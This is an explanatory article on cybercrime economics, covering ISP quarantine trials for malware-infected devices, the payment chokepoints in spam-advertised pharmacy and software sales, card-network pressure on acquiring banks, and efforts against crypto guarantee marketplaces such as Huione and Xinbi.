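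This imbalance shows that the assignment was less random than the routine suggests. The ISP had many chances to notify the owner of a server that stayed open for months, but none if the server appeared only on a single Saturday. This affects the comparison between quarantine and email less, because nearly everyone in both groups had a lasting problem. Quarantine outperformed email by between 11 and 12 points (approximate 95% interval 4 to 19), which is stronger evidence that it works better than email than the Mirai trial provides.

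*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later trial of whether customers follow the advice. The researchers worked with a Dutch ISP and its subsidiary in May and June 2019. They assigned 177 customers with malware from the Mirai family to quarantine, email or a control group that waited two weeks. A fault in the ISP's mail server stopped 43 customers from receiving their emails, so the researchers moved them to the control group, which left only 16 in the email group.

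The notice asked customers to identify their smart devices, change the devices' passwords, restart them, reset the router and change its password. It had to be this general because the ISP couldn't tell which device was infected. The researchers later reached 95 of the customers by phone. Of the 50 who had received a notice, 46 had taken at least one of the five steps, but only 12 had taken all of them. Half of those in quarantine said they had acted simply to get their internet back.

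Among the customers interviewed, 90% of those quarantined were no longer infected, compared with 73% of those emailed and 51% of those who received no notice. Following all the advice was associated with a 32% higher chance of cleanup, but this result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Receiving a notice mattered more than completing the steps. These customers may have been unusually skilled with technology, since a third of them blamed the infection on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists.

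| Study | Quarantined | Emailed | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Mirai) | 92% of 40 | 77% of 40 | 74% of 43 |
| Çetin and colleagues (open servers) | 87% of 247 | 75% of 169 | 53% of 1,000 |
| Rodríguez and colleagues (Mirai family, people interviewed) | 90% of 39 | 73% of 11 | 51% of 45 |

In all three studies, the success rate was close to 90% after quarantine and around 75% after an email. The share of problems that disappeared without a notice varied. Email looked useless in the Mirai trial largely because so many infections there were going away anyway. The studies measured success differently, and the last one had a tiny email group, but together they suggest that an email helps somewhat and quarantine helps more. An ISP that refuses to cut anyone off could still get part of the benefit by emailing infected customers.

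### Why do national programmes show so little?

If notifying customers works, countries that organise it nationally should have lower infection rates. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) looked for this effect among machines still infected with Conficker, a worm that began spreading on Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected machine tried 250 new domain names a day for instructions. Security researchers worked out how the worm generated the names, and an industry group registered or blocked them, so the machines contacted a sinkhole instead.

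Conficker is unusually useful for studying cleanup because its operators eventually abandoned the botnet, so the number of infected machines depended mainly on how quickly people removed the worm. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

Six of the 62 countries in the study had national anti-botnet programmes: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Such programmes typically collect reports of infections, pass them to ISPs and offer the owners help through a website or call centre. Asghari and colleagues found that the programmes had no visible effect on Conficker. Differences in technological development and unlicensed software use explained much of the variation between countries. Infected computers seemed to be cleaned up even more slowly than computers running Windows XP were replaced.

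Conficker may be too harsh a test. Much of Germany's response came before its centre opened in 2010, and some ISPs may have decided that a botnet without an operator wasn't worth a support call. But some of the machines also had GameOver Zeus, which criminals used to steal from bank accounts, so ISPs had some reason to worry about them.

Nine Dutch ISPs, the .nl registry and the national research network set up AbuseHUB to gather infection reports and distribute them to members, who together had over 90% of the Dutch broadband market. Van Eeten and colleagues evaluated the programme and found that members received much better data than before, but it is unclear whether this led to more cleanup. Dutch ISPs were among the cleanest in 60 countries, but they had already ranked near the top in 2011, before AbuseHUB was fully running, and had little room to rise.

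One result in AbuseHUB's favour is that its members' share of Dutch infections fell from around 80% in 2010 to around 60% in 2015, so they improved faster than other networks. But the two figures come from different datasets, and the companies that joined may already have been trying hardest to reduce infections.

In Van Eeten and colleagues' average rankings for 2015, countries with established programmes had cleaner ISPs than countries without them on only one of six measures of infection. They nevertheless write in their evaluation that the countries with established programmes generally had cleaner ISPs.

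The difference in scale helps reconcile these results with the trials. The trials followed only customers whom an ISP had already found, whereas national figures include everyone it missed. Data from Microsoft's removal tool suggested that about 1% of Windows PCs were infected at any time. According to van Eeten and colleagues, the German and Spanish national centres had notified only about one customer for every 100 infected PCs.

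Suppose a country has 100,000 infected machines and its programme reaches the owners of 1,000 of them. If providers quarantined all 1,000, and quarantine raised the remediation rate by 18 percentage points as it did in the Mirai trial, the programme would clean 180 additional machines and reduce the national total by 0.18%. Even a method that cleaned all 1,000 would reduce the total by only 1%, which is too small a change to show up in an international ranking.

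Detection limits individual ISPs in the same way. At the ISP in the Mirai trial, the researchers' sensors picked up about 150 infected addresses a day, while the Shadowserver list the company relied on had about a tenth as many. Some Dutch ISPs had made the problem worse by waiting for two independent reports before contacting anyone, to avoid false alarms. An infected machine typically has less than a 1% chance of appearing in two sources at once, so this rule would have prevented action on more than 90% of the reports.

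Finland may be an exception. It was the only country whose ISPs consistently outperformed the Dutch. Its national computer security team, telecoms regulator and main ISPs have worked together on notification and cleanup since 2005, and Finnish ISPs also run their own detection tools. That fits the explanation based on scale, although Finland's networks could be clean for other reasons.

### Why don't ISPs quarantine more people?

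Only a fraction of ISPs had a walled garden when the Mirai study came out in 2019. Building one costs money, but responding to customers after cutting their connections is the larger problem. In data from Çetin and colleagues, 1,736 quarantines led to 2,027 emails to the abuse team and 966 conversations with the help desk, or 1.7 contacts per quarantine, not counting the forms on the landing page.

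If the ISP with four million customers quarantined 1% of them (40,000) once, it would receive about 69,000 emails and conversations. A walled garden that held 100 customers at a time, each for a day, would need 400 days to quarantine them all, and many others would become infected in that time.

About 10% of the quarantined customers complained about losing service, and 3% threatened to leave, though nobody counted how many did. Combined with the result of the Mirai trial, a 3% rate would mean roughly one threat to leave for every six additional machines cleaned. Several of the customers were running small businesses on a household connection, including shops, restaurants and a medical clinic. Card terminals stopped working, and two shop owners said they had to close until the problem was fixed.

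Quarantine also puts an ISP at a disadvantage, since unhappy customers can switch to a competitor that does nothing about infections. The ISP in the Mirai trial likewise didn't quarantine customers of its cheaper brand.

Letting customers release themselves makes quarantine cheaper, and it was nearly as effective as release by staff the first time a customer was quarantined. Better explanations might also reduce complaints. In the 2019 trial, 24 of the 39 quarantined customers interviewed by Rodríguez and colleagues approved of the ISP's approach, and the most common request was for a warning before disconnection.

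### Devices that arrive infected

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* predicted that remediation rates would fall once malware on household devices could survive a restart. One such program, Hide and Seek, had appeared by 2018. Mozi, a botnet that spread from 2019, later gained the same ability on some home routers.

Some devices now contain malware before anyone plugs them in. In June 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were infecting products such as TV streaming boxes before sale, or during set-up through apps that the device requires. A month later, Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet that it said contained more than ten million uncertified Android devices. If the malware is part of the box's original software, changing the password doesn't help, and a factory reset can reinstall the malware. The safest remedy is to unplug the device permanently, but the owner then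 loses a television service.

Botnet operators can rent out these home connections as residential proxies. A paying client sends traffic through the infected device, so it reaches websites from an ordinary household's address. Unlike Mirai, a proxy doesn't have to keep searching for new victims, so it is harder for honeypots to detect and less likely to appear on the lists that trigger quarantine.

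Large disruptions avoid some of these difficulties by targeting the systems that control the devices. In January 2026, Google took legal action against domains used by IPIDEA, which it considered one of the world's largest residential proxy networks, and said this had removed millions of devices from the pool. The Dutch action against Asocks followed in May. Such operations affect more homes at once than a walled garden could in decades, and no household loses its connection, but the devices remain in place with the same weaknesses.

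Earlier cases suggest that the effect lasts only if nobody else can take control of the infected devices. Aisuru and other botnets took over Rapper Bot's. Conficker's defenders did better, but they had to block every new domain name each day. In March 2009, two small mistakes let the operators back into part of the botnet, and they installed a version that generated 50,000 names a day.

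## Which part of the spam business was hardest to replace?

Cleaning up infected machines makes spam harder to deliver, but spammers who sell goods also need domain names, servers, a supplier and a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories*, the study that traced the Viagra email to a bank in Baku, Levchenko and colleagues examined how many firms provided each of these and how easily a spammer could replace them. They concluded that banks were the hardest to replace.

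### Spam as outsourced advertising

Around 2000, a spammer might have run the whole business alone. By 2010, most worked on commission for an affiliate program, and they commonly rented botnets. The program supplied the design of the online shop and sometimes the domain name. After a customer clicked "checkout", the program collected the card details, arranged the payment, dealt with complaints and ordered the goods from a supplier, who posted them directly to the customer.

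*PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analyses records from three pharmacy programs, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, that leaked during a feud between rival programs. The three had total sales of over $185 million. Spammers could switch programs freely, so a botnet kept its value if one program closed. The programs paid affiliates only for advertising that led to sales, and left the risk of breaking into computers to the spammers. The top 10% of affiliates brought in 75 to 90% of the revenue. Half of GlavMed's affiliates earned less than $292 a year, while the five highest earners across the three programs each made over $1 million in twelve months.

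An affiliate program handled payments for all its affiliates, so researchers could usually identify the bank behind all of its shops by buying from one of them.

### From a billion links to 45 programs

The researchers collected links from spam between August and October 2010. Seven collections came from outside partners, including anti-spam companies. The researchers gathered more by running spam-sending malware on isolated machines and recording the messages it tried to send.

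| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Links received | 968.9 million |
| Different links | 93.2 million |
| Different domains | 17.8 million |
| Domains the researchers crawled | 3.5 million |
| Domains of shops selling the goods studied | 69,002 |
| Groups of similar shop pages | 1,039 |
| Affiliate programs or shop brands | 45 |
| Orders attempted | 120 |
| Orders authorised | 76 |
| Orders settled | 56 |
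| Orders delivered | 49 |

Most of the 17.8 million domains were decoys, random .com addresses that the Rustock botnet put in its messages to overwhelm blacklists. Links to the same domain nearly always led to the same program, so the researchers gave priority to domains they hadn't seen before. The 3.5 million domains they crawled appeared in 98% of the links received.

Kanich, Chachra and colleagues had to disguise their visits to spam sites, as they describe in *No Plan Survives Contact*. Many sites blocked an internet address after too many visits from it, and some showed pop-ups that only a mouse click would close. The researchers spread their visits over many addresses and used a cluster of machines, each running up to 100 copies of an ordinary web browser that clicked as a person would. Other software recorded each domain's registrar, name servers and web hosts.

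The researchers next had to find out who ran the shops. They used software to group pages whose code was about 75% alike, then used brand names such as Viagra, Rolex and Microsoft to identify the groups selling medicines, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software. To match these groups to programs, they looked for telltale patterns in the pages, with help from the source code of GlavMed's and RX-Promotion's shops, which they had acquired. In *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), published in the computing magazine *;login:*, Savage, who co-wrote the paper, recalls looking at tens of thousands of pages himself to check the results.

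Of the 45 programs, 30 sold medicines or herbal products, 10 sold replicas and 5 sold software. The pharmacies accounted for 93% of the spam.

### Buying from spammers

The researchers then tried to buy something from each major program, placing 120 orders worth $10,400 in one month. An issuing bank authorises a card payment by confirming that the card is valid and reserving the money. The payment settles when the money moves to the acquiring bank. Authorisation was enough to identify the acquiring bank, so the 76 authorised orders were useful even though only 56 settled. Almost half of the failed orders were at ZedCash, which sold herbal products and replicas. It may have suspected fraud because the researchers ordered so much.

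Finding a suitable payment card was surprisingly hard. Ordinary gift cards gave no access to the number that identifies the acquiring bank. Savage told ;login: that the group eventually found a supermarket card that provided the number, but new US reporting rules led its provider to stop international payments. Chris Kanich, then a doctoral student, rang card issuers until one agreed to create a new card for each purchase and share the full records.

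University lawyers helped set the rules for the purchases. The researchers bought only non-prescription medicines and software they already had a licence for. No program received more than $277.

Kanich explained in the comments on Schneier's *Spam as a Business* (2011) that the orders were meant to cover as many programs as possible and identify each one's bank, not to be a random sample. If all of a program's shops use the same bank, a few orders are enough to identify it. Orders from different shops in the same program confirmed that they did, with only two exceptions.

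### Registrars, hosts and suppliers

Levchenko and colleagues compared the links in the chain by calculating how much of the spam would stop working if the leading firms at each link refused to serve it. They gave more weight to domains that appeared in more spam.

| Link | Concentration | What replacement involved |
|---|---|---|
| Registrars | NauNet, in Russia, had almost 40% | Minutes, and often under $1 per domain in bulk |
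| Name servers | Evolva Telecom, in Romania, had almost 9% | New servers on demand, at the same prices as web hosting |
| Web hosts | Evolva Telecom had just over 10% | Bulletproof hosting from $30 a month, or hacked machines at $5 to $200 per thousand |
| Acquiring banks | Azerigazbank had over 60%, and three banks had over 95% | Days or weeks, set-up fees and the possible loss of money held by the bank |
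| Suppliers | 13 seen, but no market shares measured | Not measured, but alternatives were probably plentiful |

Domains were easy to replace, even though their registration was concentrated. NauNet alone could have suspended almost two-fifths of the domains, weighted by spam. About 900 registrars were accredited to sell general endings such as .com, far fewer than the number of possible hosts, and some were much less tolerant of spam than others. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another almost immediately, and some of the same researchers had already found that spammers easily worked around action by registrars.

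Web hosting was less concentrated by company but very concentrated by machine, with over 80% of the spam leading to sites at 100 internet addresses. Switching those machines off would have stopped most of the sites only briefly, because spammers could have replaced them using thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers. The calculation assumed that a site would stay up until every network serving it had acted. That is realistic for criminals who keep spare servers, but it makes hosting look less concentrated than if one removal were enough.

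RX-Promotion's accounts support this assessment. Between March and September 2010, RX-Promotion spent 1.5% of its revenue on domains and 0.8% on servers and hosting, according to McCoy and colleagues. If both costs had doubled, its profit would have fallen from about 16% of revenue to 14%.

There is less evidence on suppliers. Nearly all the tablets came from India, all the replicas from China and most of the herbal products from within the United States. Levchenko and colleagues found no obvious bottleneck, but they had ordered only a few products. The leaked records suggest a program could have afforded a more expensive supplier. GlavMed and SpamIt sold Viagra for about 25 times what they paid for it, and in the orders with detailed records, delivery cost them more than the drugs did.

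### Why three banks had 95%

The concentration among banks follows from the concentration among affiliate programs. A few programs sent most of the spam, and each relied mainly on one bank. Adding up the spam volumes in *Click Trajectories* by bank gives almost exactly the paper's result:

| Main acquiring bank | Largest programs using it | Their share of the spam studied |
|---|---|---|
| Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan | RX-Promotion, Mailien, GlavMed, World Pharmacy | 62% |
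| St. Kitts-Nevis-Anguilla National Bank | ZedCash | 19% |
| DnB Nord, Latvia | EvaPharmacy, Online Pharmacy | 14% |

"Click Trajectories" reports that 13 banks handled all 76 orders, although its table lists 14, and that the three largest handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Press accounts often mix up these figures. Schneier, for example, quotes one in which 13 banks handled 95% of the 76 orders.

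That 95% is a share of spam, which can differ widely from a share of sales. GlavMed and SpamIt, which belonged to the same organisation, sold $18.0 million of goods in the first four months of 2010. RX-Promotion sold $12.8 million in the whole year, yet that autumn it had more than twice GlavMed's share of the spam. GlavMed relied mainly on search engines to find customers. The difference hardly affects the conclusion here, since GlavMed and RX-Promotion both used Azerigazbank.

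The leaked records also show that GlavMed and SpamIt tried 21 payment providers, the middlemen between a shop and its acquiring bank, but three of them handled 84% of the revenue. Almost half of the 21 never processed a significant amount. This suggests that the programs wanted more ways to take payment than they could find.

### What a program lost with its bank

The main argument for targeting banks was that they were hard to replace. If they had been easy to replace, Clayton, Moore and Christin's warning about concentration would apply, since spammers might have chosen Azerigazbank only because it was slightly cheaper than many other banks.

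Levchenko and colleagues thought there were few alternatives. Only Visa and Mastercard had enough cardholders in Western countries to reach most of spam's customers. Thousands of banks belonged to their networks, but few would knowingly accept merchants in businesses the industry calls "high-risk". Those that did usually made lengthy checks before opening an account. The researchers also looked for middlemen who would let a merchant use an existing account, and found none who could arrange it in less than five days.

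Closing an account could also cost a program money it had already earned. If a customer disputes a payment and the merchant has vanished, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund, so banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) say in *Priceless* that banks commonly hold back 10% for 90 to 180 days, and that a merchant accused of a crime can lose the entire holdback. In a presentation on the research, Savage (2013) called this loss a "big deal".

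According to its accounts, RX-Promotion's sales averaged $1.1 million a month, so a 10% holdback over six months would come to about $670,000. Losing that money would have reduced the program's profit for the period by around three-fifths.

The delay would have done more harm the more often it happened. Suppose the three banks closed all their spam-related accounts every 90 days. By the formula in the first section, with the three banks' share at 95%, programs would lose about 5% of their business if they needed five days to find another bank (95% × 5 / 90), and about 22% if they needed three weeks (95% × 21 / 90).

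Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programs kept the same bank, and most of those that moved chose another bank already in the data. The researchers took this as evidence that few other banks were available. But the one bank new to the data, Bank Standard in Azerbaijan, had attracted RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien, which together had sent 59% of the spam. The biggest programs could evidently find a replacement, though the orders don't show how long it took or what it cost. Savage acknowledged in the comments on Schneier's post that banks did change over time. He argued that losing a bank cost much more than losing a domain or a botnet.

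### Blocking payments at the buyer's bank

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressing the acquiring banks to drop these merchants would work. It would probably take longer than the programs needed to open new accounts. The sales might be legal in the countries concerned, since patent and trademark protection varies by country. Many people there also sympathised with the spammers' view that Western governments were just protecting their own drug companies.

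The 2011 paper "Click Trajectories" proposed stopping payments through the banks that issue cards to Western buyers. Before an issuing bank approves a payment, it can see which acquiring bank is requesting the money and a code for the type of goods. US issuers could keep a list of banks that served spammers' shops and refuse online payments to them under certain codes, such as the one for pharmacies. US issuers were already blocking some online gambling payments similarly.

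Most of the money came from countries where refusing payments could work. In the leaked records, 75% of GlavMed's and SpamIt's orders came from the United States, and 97% came from the US, Canada, Australia and Europe. US law also provided grounds for refusing payments for counterfeit goods and unlawfully sold medicines, although this was harder to justify for herbal products.

The proposal relied on speed. In a comment on CircleID's *University of California Identifies the Next Hard Target*, Savage explained that an investigator could place an order and identify the shop's new bank from the authorisation record a minute later, while the shop would need days to find another bank. This would give defenders the speed advantage that attackers usually have.

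For example, suppose a program needs five days to find a bank and issuers need one day to discover and block it. If the program looks for a new bank only after losing the last, it can take card payments on one day in six. To take them every day, it would need a new bank each day that issuers had not already blocked. If issuers also took five days, their advantage would shrink, and the program could take payments half the time.

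Suresh Ramasubramanian, the anti-spam specialist who wrote the CircleID article, expected shops to turn to virtual currencies or informal money-transfer networks. Savage replied that criminals might pay each other this way but ordinary customers would not. The leaked records support Savage's view, since Visa, Mastercard and American Express accounted for about 96% of GlavMed's and SpamIt's revenue.

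Ramasubramanian's other objection is harder to answer. Most customers wanted the pills and received them, so few asked for refunds. Issuing banks therefore lacked their usual reason to refuse a merchant's payments. Savage said the researchers couldn't yet tell whether issuers had enough incentive to act.

Blocking pharmacy payments to a particular bank would also affect any honest pharmacy that used it, and the method works only if the codes are right. In the study, all the software purchases and 85% of the pharmacy purchases had the correct code, probably because Visa imposed large fines for disguising risky sales. But ZedCash used a vague code for direct marketing, and McCoy and colleagues found that miscoding of pharmacy sales became common after Visa tightened its rules in 2011. If issuers couldn't trust the codes, they would have to refuse every online payment to a listed bank, which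 would harm many more honest merchants.

### Sales the study didn't cover

The 95% figure covers three kinds of goods over three months in 2010. The 45 programs accounted for 38% of the links the researchers received. The rest included Rustock's decoys and links to other businesses, such as pornography and gambling, which the researchers left out for institutional reasons. Pornography and gambling were probably each more common in spam than software was, and they may have used different banks.

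The researchers had only 76 authorised orders, so they could easily have missed a program's second bank. They also paid only with Visa cards. Mastercard payments made up 23% of GlavMed's and SpamIt's revenue and may have gone through banks that don't appear in the data.

The comparison also excluded the people who sent the spam. The researchers tried to analyse delivery but left it out of the paper. The leaked records suggest that good spammers were also hard to replace. Stopping the top three to ten affiliates would have affected 25 to 40% of a program's revenue. But the affiliates were the wrongdoers themselves, and no firm could stop them all by closing an account.

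The study provides no evidence about spam that sells nothing, such as phishing emails, which appear to come from a bank or other trusted organisation and are meant to steal passwords. A thief with a stolen password may empty the victim's account without opening a merchant account that an acquiring bank could close.

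## What happened when spammers lost their banks?

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could get acquiring banks to drop spammers' shops quickly enough, and proposed that the buyers' own banks refuse the payments instead. Card networks and brand owners put pressure on the acquiring banks anyway. McCoy and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, measured the results in *Priceless*. The pressure worked better than the earlier paper had predicted, though much better against counterfeit software than against medicines.

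### From a test purchase to a closed account

In June 2011, Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk merchants. Banks that wanted to sign up new pharmacies needed $100 million in equity capital and a good record of managing risk. Visa also raised its fines, which grew with each further violation. At about the same time, brand owners, payment companies and the White House's intellectual property coordinator agreed on a faster way to handle complaints about counterfeits.

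A brand owner starts a complaint by making a test purchase from the shop, then gives the card network evidence that the shop is infringing the brand's rights. The network identifies the shop's acquiring bank and asks it to act or pay a fine. A bank that keeps breaking the rules can eventually lose the right to open merchant accounts, so it usually closes the shop's account. It can pay any fine with money it has held back from the shop's sales. The shop then needs another bank, and banks that accept high-risk merchants may ask for money up front and a record of high sales with few disputed payments.

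Banks and middlemen took on such merchants because the fees were high, often 10% of sales or more, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. Whether the fees were worth the risk depended on how soon a complaint arrived, so fast complaints are much more of a deterrent than slow ones. In an invented example, a program sells $200,000 of pills a month. Its bank spends $10,000 vetting the program before opening the account, then charges 10% of sales and holds back another 10% for six months. After a year, the bank has earned $240,000 in fees and can pay a $50,000 fine from the $120,000 it is holding. If the same fine comes after one month, the bank has earned only $20,000 and holds only $20,000, so it loses $20,000 overall once the cost of vetting is included.

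### What 429 purchases revealed

The researchers bought from 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs over about two years, always with Visa cards. Of 676 attempted orders, 429 succeeded, and the payments went through 30 banks. This time, the card issuers' records also identified the individual merchant account behind each order. The researchers obtained details of about 170 complaints brand owners had made against more than 25 programs, mostly from November 2011 onwards. They also read private forums and joined about a dozen programs as affiliates, which gave them access to the operators' announcements.

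A merchant has little reason to give up an account that works. Amazon charged one of the researchers through the same account two years apart, and the pharmacy program 33Drugs kept one account at a Latvian bank for over a year. But after a complaint, all but a handful of accounts disappeared within 30 days.

PharmCash was one of the slower cases. It lost two accounts, at banks in Mauritius and Georgia, within two months of the first complaints. It opened new ones at the same banks, lost those after more complaints, and moved to two banks in China.

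The researchers checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from a program after one of its accounts had disappeared. The table combines their categories:

| Next purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
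| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly led programs to lose their banks. After a complaint, about 90% of accounts were not replaced by another at the same bank, compared with 64% where the researchers knew of no complaint. These figures are less clear about whether complaints put programs out of business. Pharmacies that lost an account after a complaint were slightly less likely to stop taking payments than those that lost one for other reasons. Software programs were more likely to stop after a complaint, but with only 16 accounts the difference could be due to chance.

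A larger sample wouldn't fix the comparison's other weaknesses. Brand owners chose which programs to complain about, and the researchers may not have known of every complaint. Some programs had learned to recognise test buyers, so a refused order didn't always mean a shop had lost its bank.

### Software sellers close, pharmacies move

The sellers' conversations with each other provide better evidence of closures. In November 2011, Microsoft began filing complaints against the accounts of every major program selling counterfeit copies of its software. When a program found a new bank, Microsoft complained again.

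Until then, four banks had handled the payments for 13 software programs. Three of the four soon disappeared from the data, and the programs tried eleven other banks. The complaints were only part of the cause, because a Baltic banking crisis that month also affected one of the three, Latvijas Krajbanka.

OEMPay told its affiliates in late November that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. "The sun is setting on the OEM era", wrote a member of a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, the same member reported that all the programs had closed. At least two survived by dropping the complaining company's products, but the researchers later estimated that 90% had closed.

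McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the campaign's thoroughness. It covered all the programs and followed each one to its next bank, so even a bank that specialised in risky merchants could expect trouble within weeks and would not find the programs worth having as clients.

The pharmacies faced fewer and less systematic complaints, and their business was larger and more profitable. By early 2011, two of the three banks that had served most spam-advertised shops had dropped them or were handling far fewer of their payments. GlavMed and RX-Promotion were among six programs that moved to Bank Standard in the same month, and later to a third bank in Baku. The six probably shared a payment provider, which would have needed to find only one new bank for all of them. Other programs went to Latvia, Mauritius, Georgia and China.

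Moving to a new bank was still costly. In March 2012, one affiliate said that most programs were seeing many orders declined or cancelled, and complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". On June 29, GlavMed told its affiliates that it would take no new orders until it could process payments again. CashAdmin closed, explaining that processing orders had begun to cost more than the orders brought in.

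These messages show that losing a bank hurt individual programs, but nobody measured whether fewer people bought pills overall. Customers of a closed program may have gone to one that still took cards. Google (2015) later listed disrupting payments for illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software among its academic partners' successes, a claim that is easier to justify for software than for pharmacies.

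### How much profit was there to lose?

The leaked records in *PharmaLeaks* help explain why the programs were vulnerable. McCoy and colleagues reconstructed RX-Promotion's finances from its balance sheets for March to September 2010:

| RX-Promotion | Per $100 of sales |
|---|---|
| Affiliates' commissions | $38.10 |
| Goods and delivery | $17.60 |
| Payment processing | $13.20 |
| Other direct costs | $1.90 |
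| Overheads, including $1.40 in fines | $12.80 |
| Profit | $16.30 |

Processing payments cost the business almost as much as it made in profit. If that cost had doubled, as could happen to a program forced to use riskier middlemen, the profit would have fallen to about $3. GlavMed and SpamIt had similar margins, between 10 and 20%.

Losing sales would also have wiped out the profit fairly quickly. Commissions, goods and processing cost nothing without orders, but staff and servers still have to be paid for. If all the overheads were fixed, RX-Promotion would have broken even after losing 56% of its sales, equivalent to about 17 days of card payments in a month.

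A real interruption supports this estimate. RX-Promotion sold opiates and other controlled drugs, which made up 48% of its revenue when it could take card payments for them. Those payments went through accounts that an Icelandic bank closed on May 10, 2010, after Visa complained. It took RX-Promotion's payment provider until August 2 to replace them with accounts at banks in Azerbaijan.

Replacing the accounts took 12 weeks, much longer than the days or weeks that Levchenko and colleagues expected, probably because few banks would handle payments for controlled drugs. RX-Promotion could still sell its other products, but it paid large fines and lost money in at least one month. It then recovered, and its September profit exceeded 30% of revenue.

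The leaked records also weaken one argument for targeting banks, which is that a merchant whose account closes would be badly hurt by losing the money the bank holds back. That money could exceed $1 million, but GlavMed and SpamIt's operators routinely assumed they might never recover it. Losing it would still reduce their income, but they had planned for it.

### How the sellers adapted

Many programs tried to keep out test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programs phoned customers to confirm orders, and others asked for identity documents or a prescription. These checks made investigations slower and more expensive, but they also drove away real customers. After one program started asking for photo identification, an affiliate said only about 10% of orders were going through. Some programs served only existing customers. Repeat orders made up 27% of GlavMed's revenue and 38% of SpamIt's, so a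 program that turned away new customers would give up most of its sales.

Other programs disguised what they were selling. By the last two months of the study, in 2012, almost 70% of pharmacy payments had the wrong code for the type of goods. Accounts opened under a false description were easier to lose than the old ones, because the false description itself broke the card networks' rules. Banks often closed these accounts as soon as they found out, even if the complaint didn't come from a brand owner.

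If a shop's account was correctly described, only the owner of a brand could complain that the shop was infringing it. Some pharmacies therefore replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions, although customers who knew the name Viagra might not recognise sildenafil citrate. The more cautious programs kept accounts at several banks, which cost more but let them keep taking payments if one bank dropped them.

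A few spammers gave up on cards and tried money transfers, payments from customers' bank accounts, PayPal and Bitcoin. None of these worked for the software sellers. McCoy and colleagues thought the success of such methods would depend partly on whether other shops still offered easier ways to pay.

### Crimes that don't need card payments

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a typical online investment fraud, the criminal spends weeks gaining someone's trust, then persuades them to buy cryptocurrency and send it to a fake trading site. Neither crime needs a merchant account, so no acquiring bank has to refund the victim if the criminal disappears. Banks therefore don't have that reason to refuse the payment.

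These criminals still depend on intermediaries. They use exchanges to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Many of the criminals hold their funds in stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The company that issues a stablecoin may be able to freeze it, as Tether can with USDT. Fraudsters buy things like money laundering, stolen data and deepfake software through guarantee marketplaces, which operate mainly on the messaging app Telegram. The marketplace holds a buyer's payment until the seller delivers.

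Elliptic, which traces cryptocurrency payments, considers Huione Guarantee the largest illicit online marketplace ever recorded. It belonged to the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group. In May 2025, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) began to designate the group as a "primary money laundering concern". Telegram banned thousands of the marketplace's channels soon afterwards, and Huione announced that it was closing. According to RUSI, a British security think tank, this was closer to a rebranding, because Huione encouraged its merchants to move to another marketplace, Tudou Guarantee. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Huione had bought 30% of Tudou five months earlier.

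After Telegram banned Huione, its receipts fell close to zero while Tudou's rose to Huione's former level, according to Elliptic data published in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. But TRM Labs, a competing tracing company, reported in *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* that Huione still had half its 2024 peak volume and was probably merging with Tudou or operating through it. TRM Labs also found that daily payments to Xinbi Guarantee, which Telegram had banned too, rose by 90% after it returned to the app. The two companies disagree about where the money went, but neither found a lasting fall in the trade as a whole.

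According to a later Elliptic analysis quoted in Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*, Tudou and Xinbi together handled almost $2 billion a month, and the markets as a whole were larger than ever. Tudou stopped operating in January 2026. Xinbi was already growing as its rivals declined. TRM Labs estimates that Xinbi's daily receipts nearly doubled between May and December 2025 (cited in Muncaster, 2026, *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee*).

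Two marketplaces handled an enormous trade, but they weren't chokepoints, because sellers could replace them almost at once. A money launderer who lost a Telegram channel could move to another that Huione had ready, whereas a pharmacy that lost its bank had to persuade another bank to take the risk.

### Freezing the money

All payments on the Xinbi marketplace were in USDT, so one company, Tether, could freeze money anywhere in it. In September 2026, the US government imposed sanctions on Xinbi, obtained a warrant to seize its Telegram channels and seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. Tether cooperated. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that two of the wallets, containing $12 million, had collected payments from the marketplace's sellers.

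The $52.8 million was small for Xinbi, which had processed at least $24 billion by Elliptic's estimate and $36 billion by TRM Labs'. Xinbi and Tudou together had handled almost $2 billion a month, which is more than $52.8 million on an average day. Such seizures are still large by past standards. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) sought 225 million USDT connected to thefts from more than 430 suspected victims. That is over half of the nearly $400 million that, according to Fortune (2025), a specialist unit of the US Secret Service had seized in a decade.

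Xinbi responded by announcing a move to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Tether will lose its power over the marketplace if sellers and their customers accept USDD. Otherwise, the freeze may do lasting damage, much as Visa's rules did to shops whose customers wouldn't pay any other way. Tom Robinson of Elliptic told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch but the sanctions would make this very difficult.

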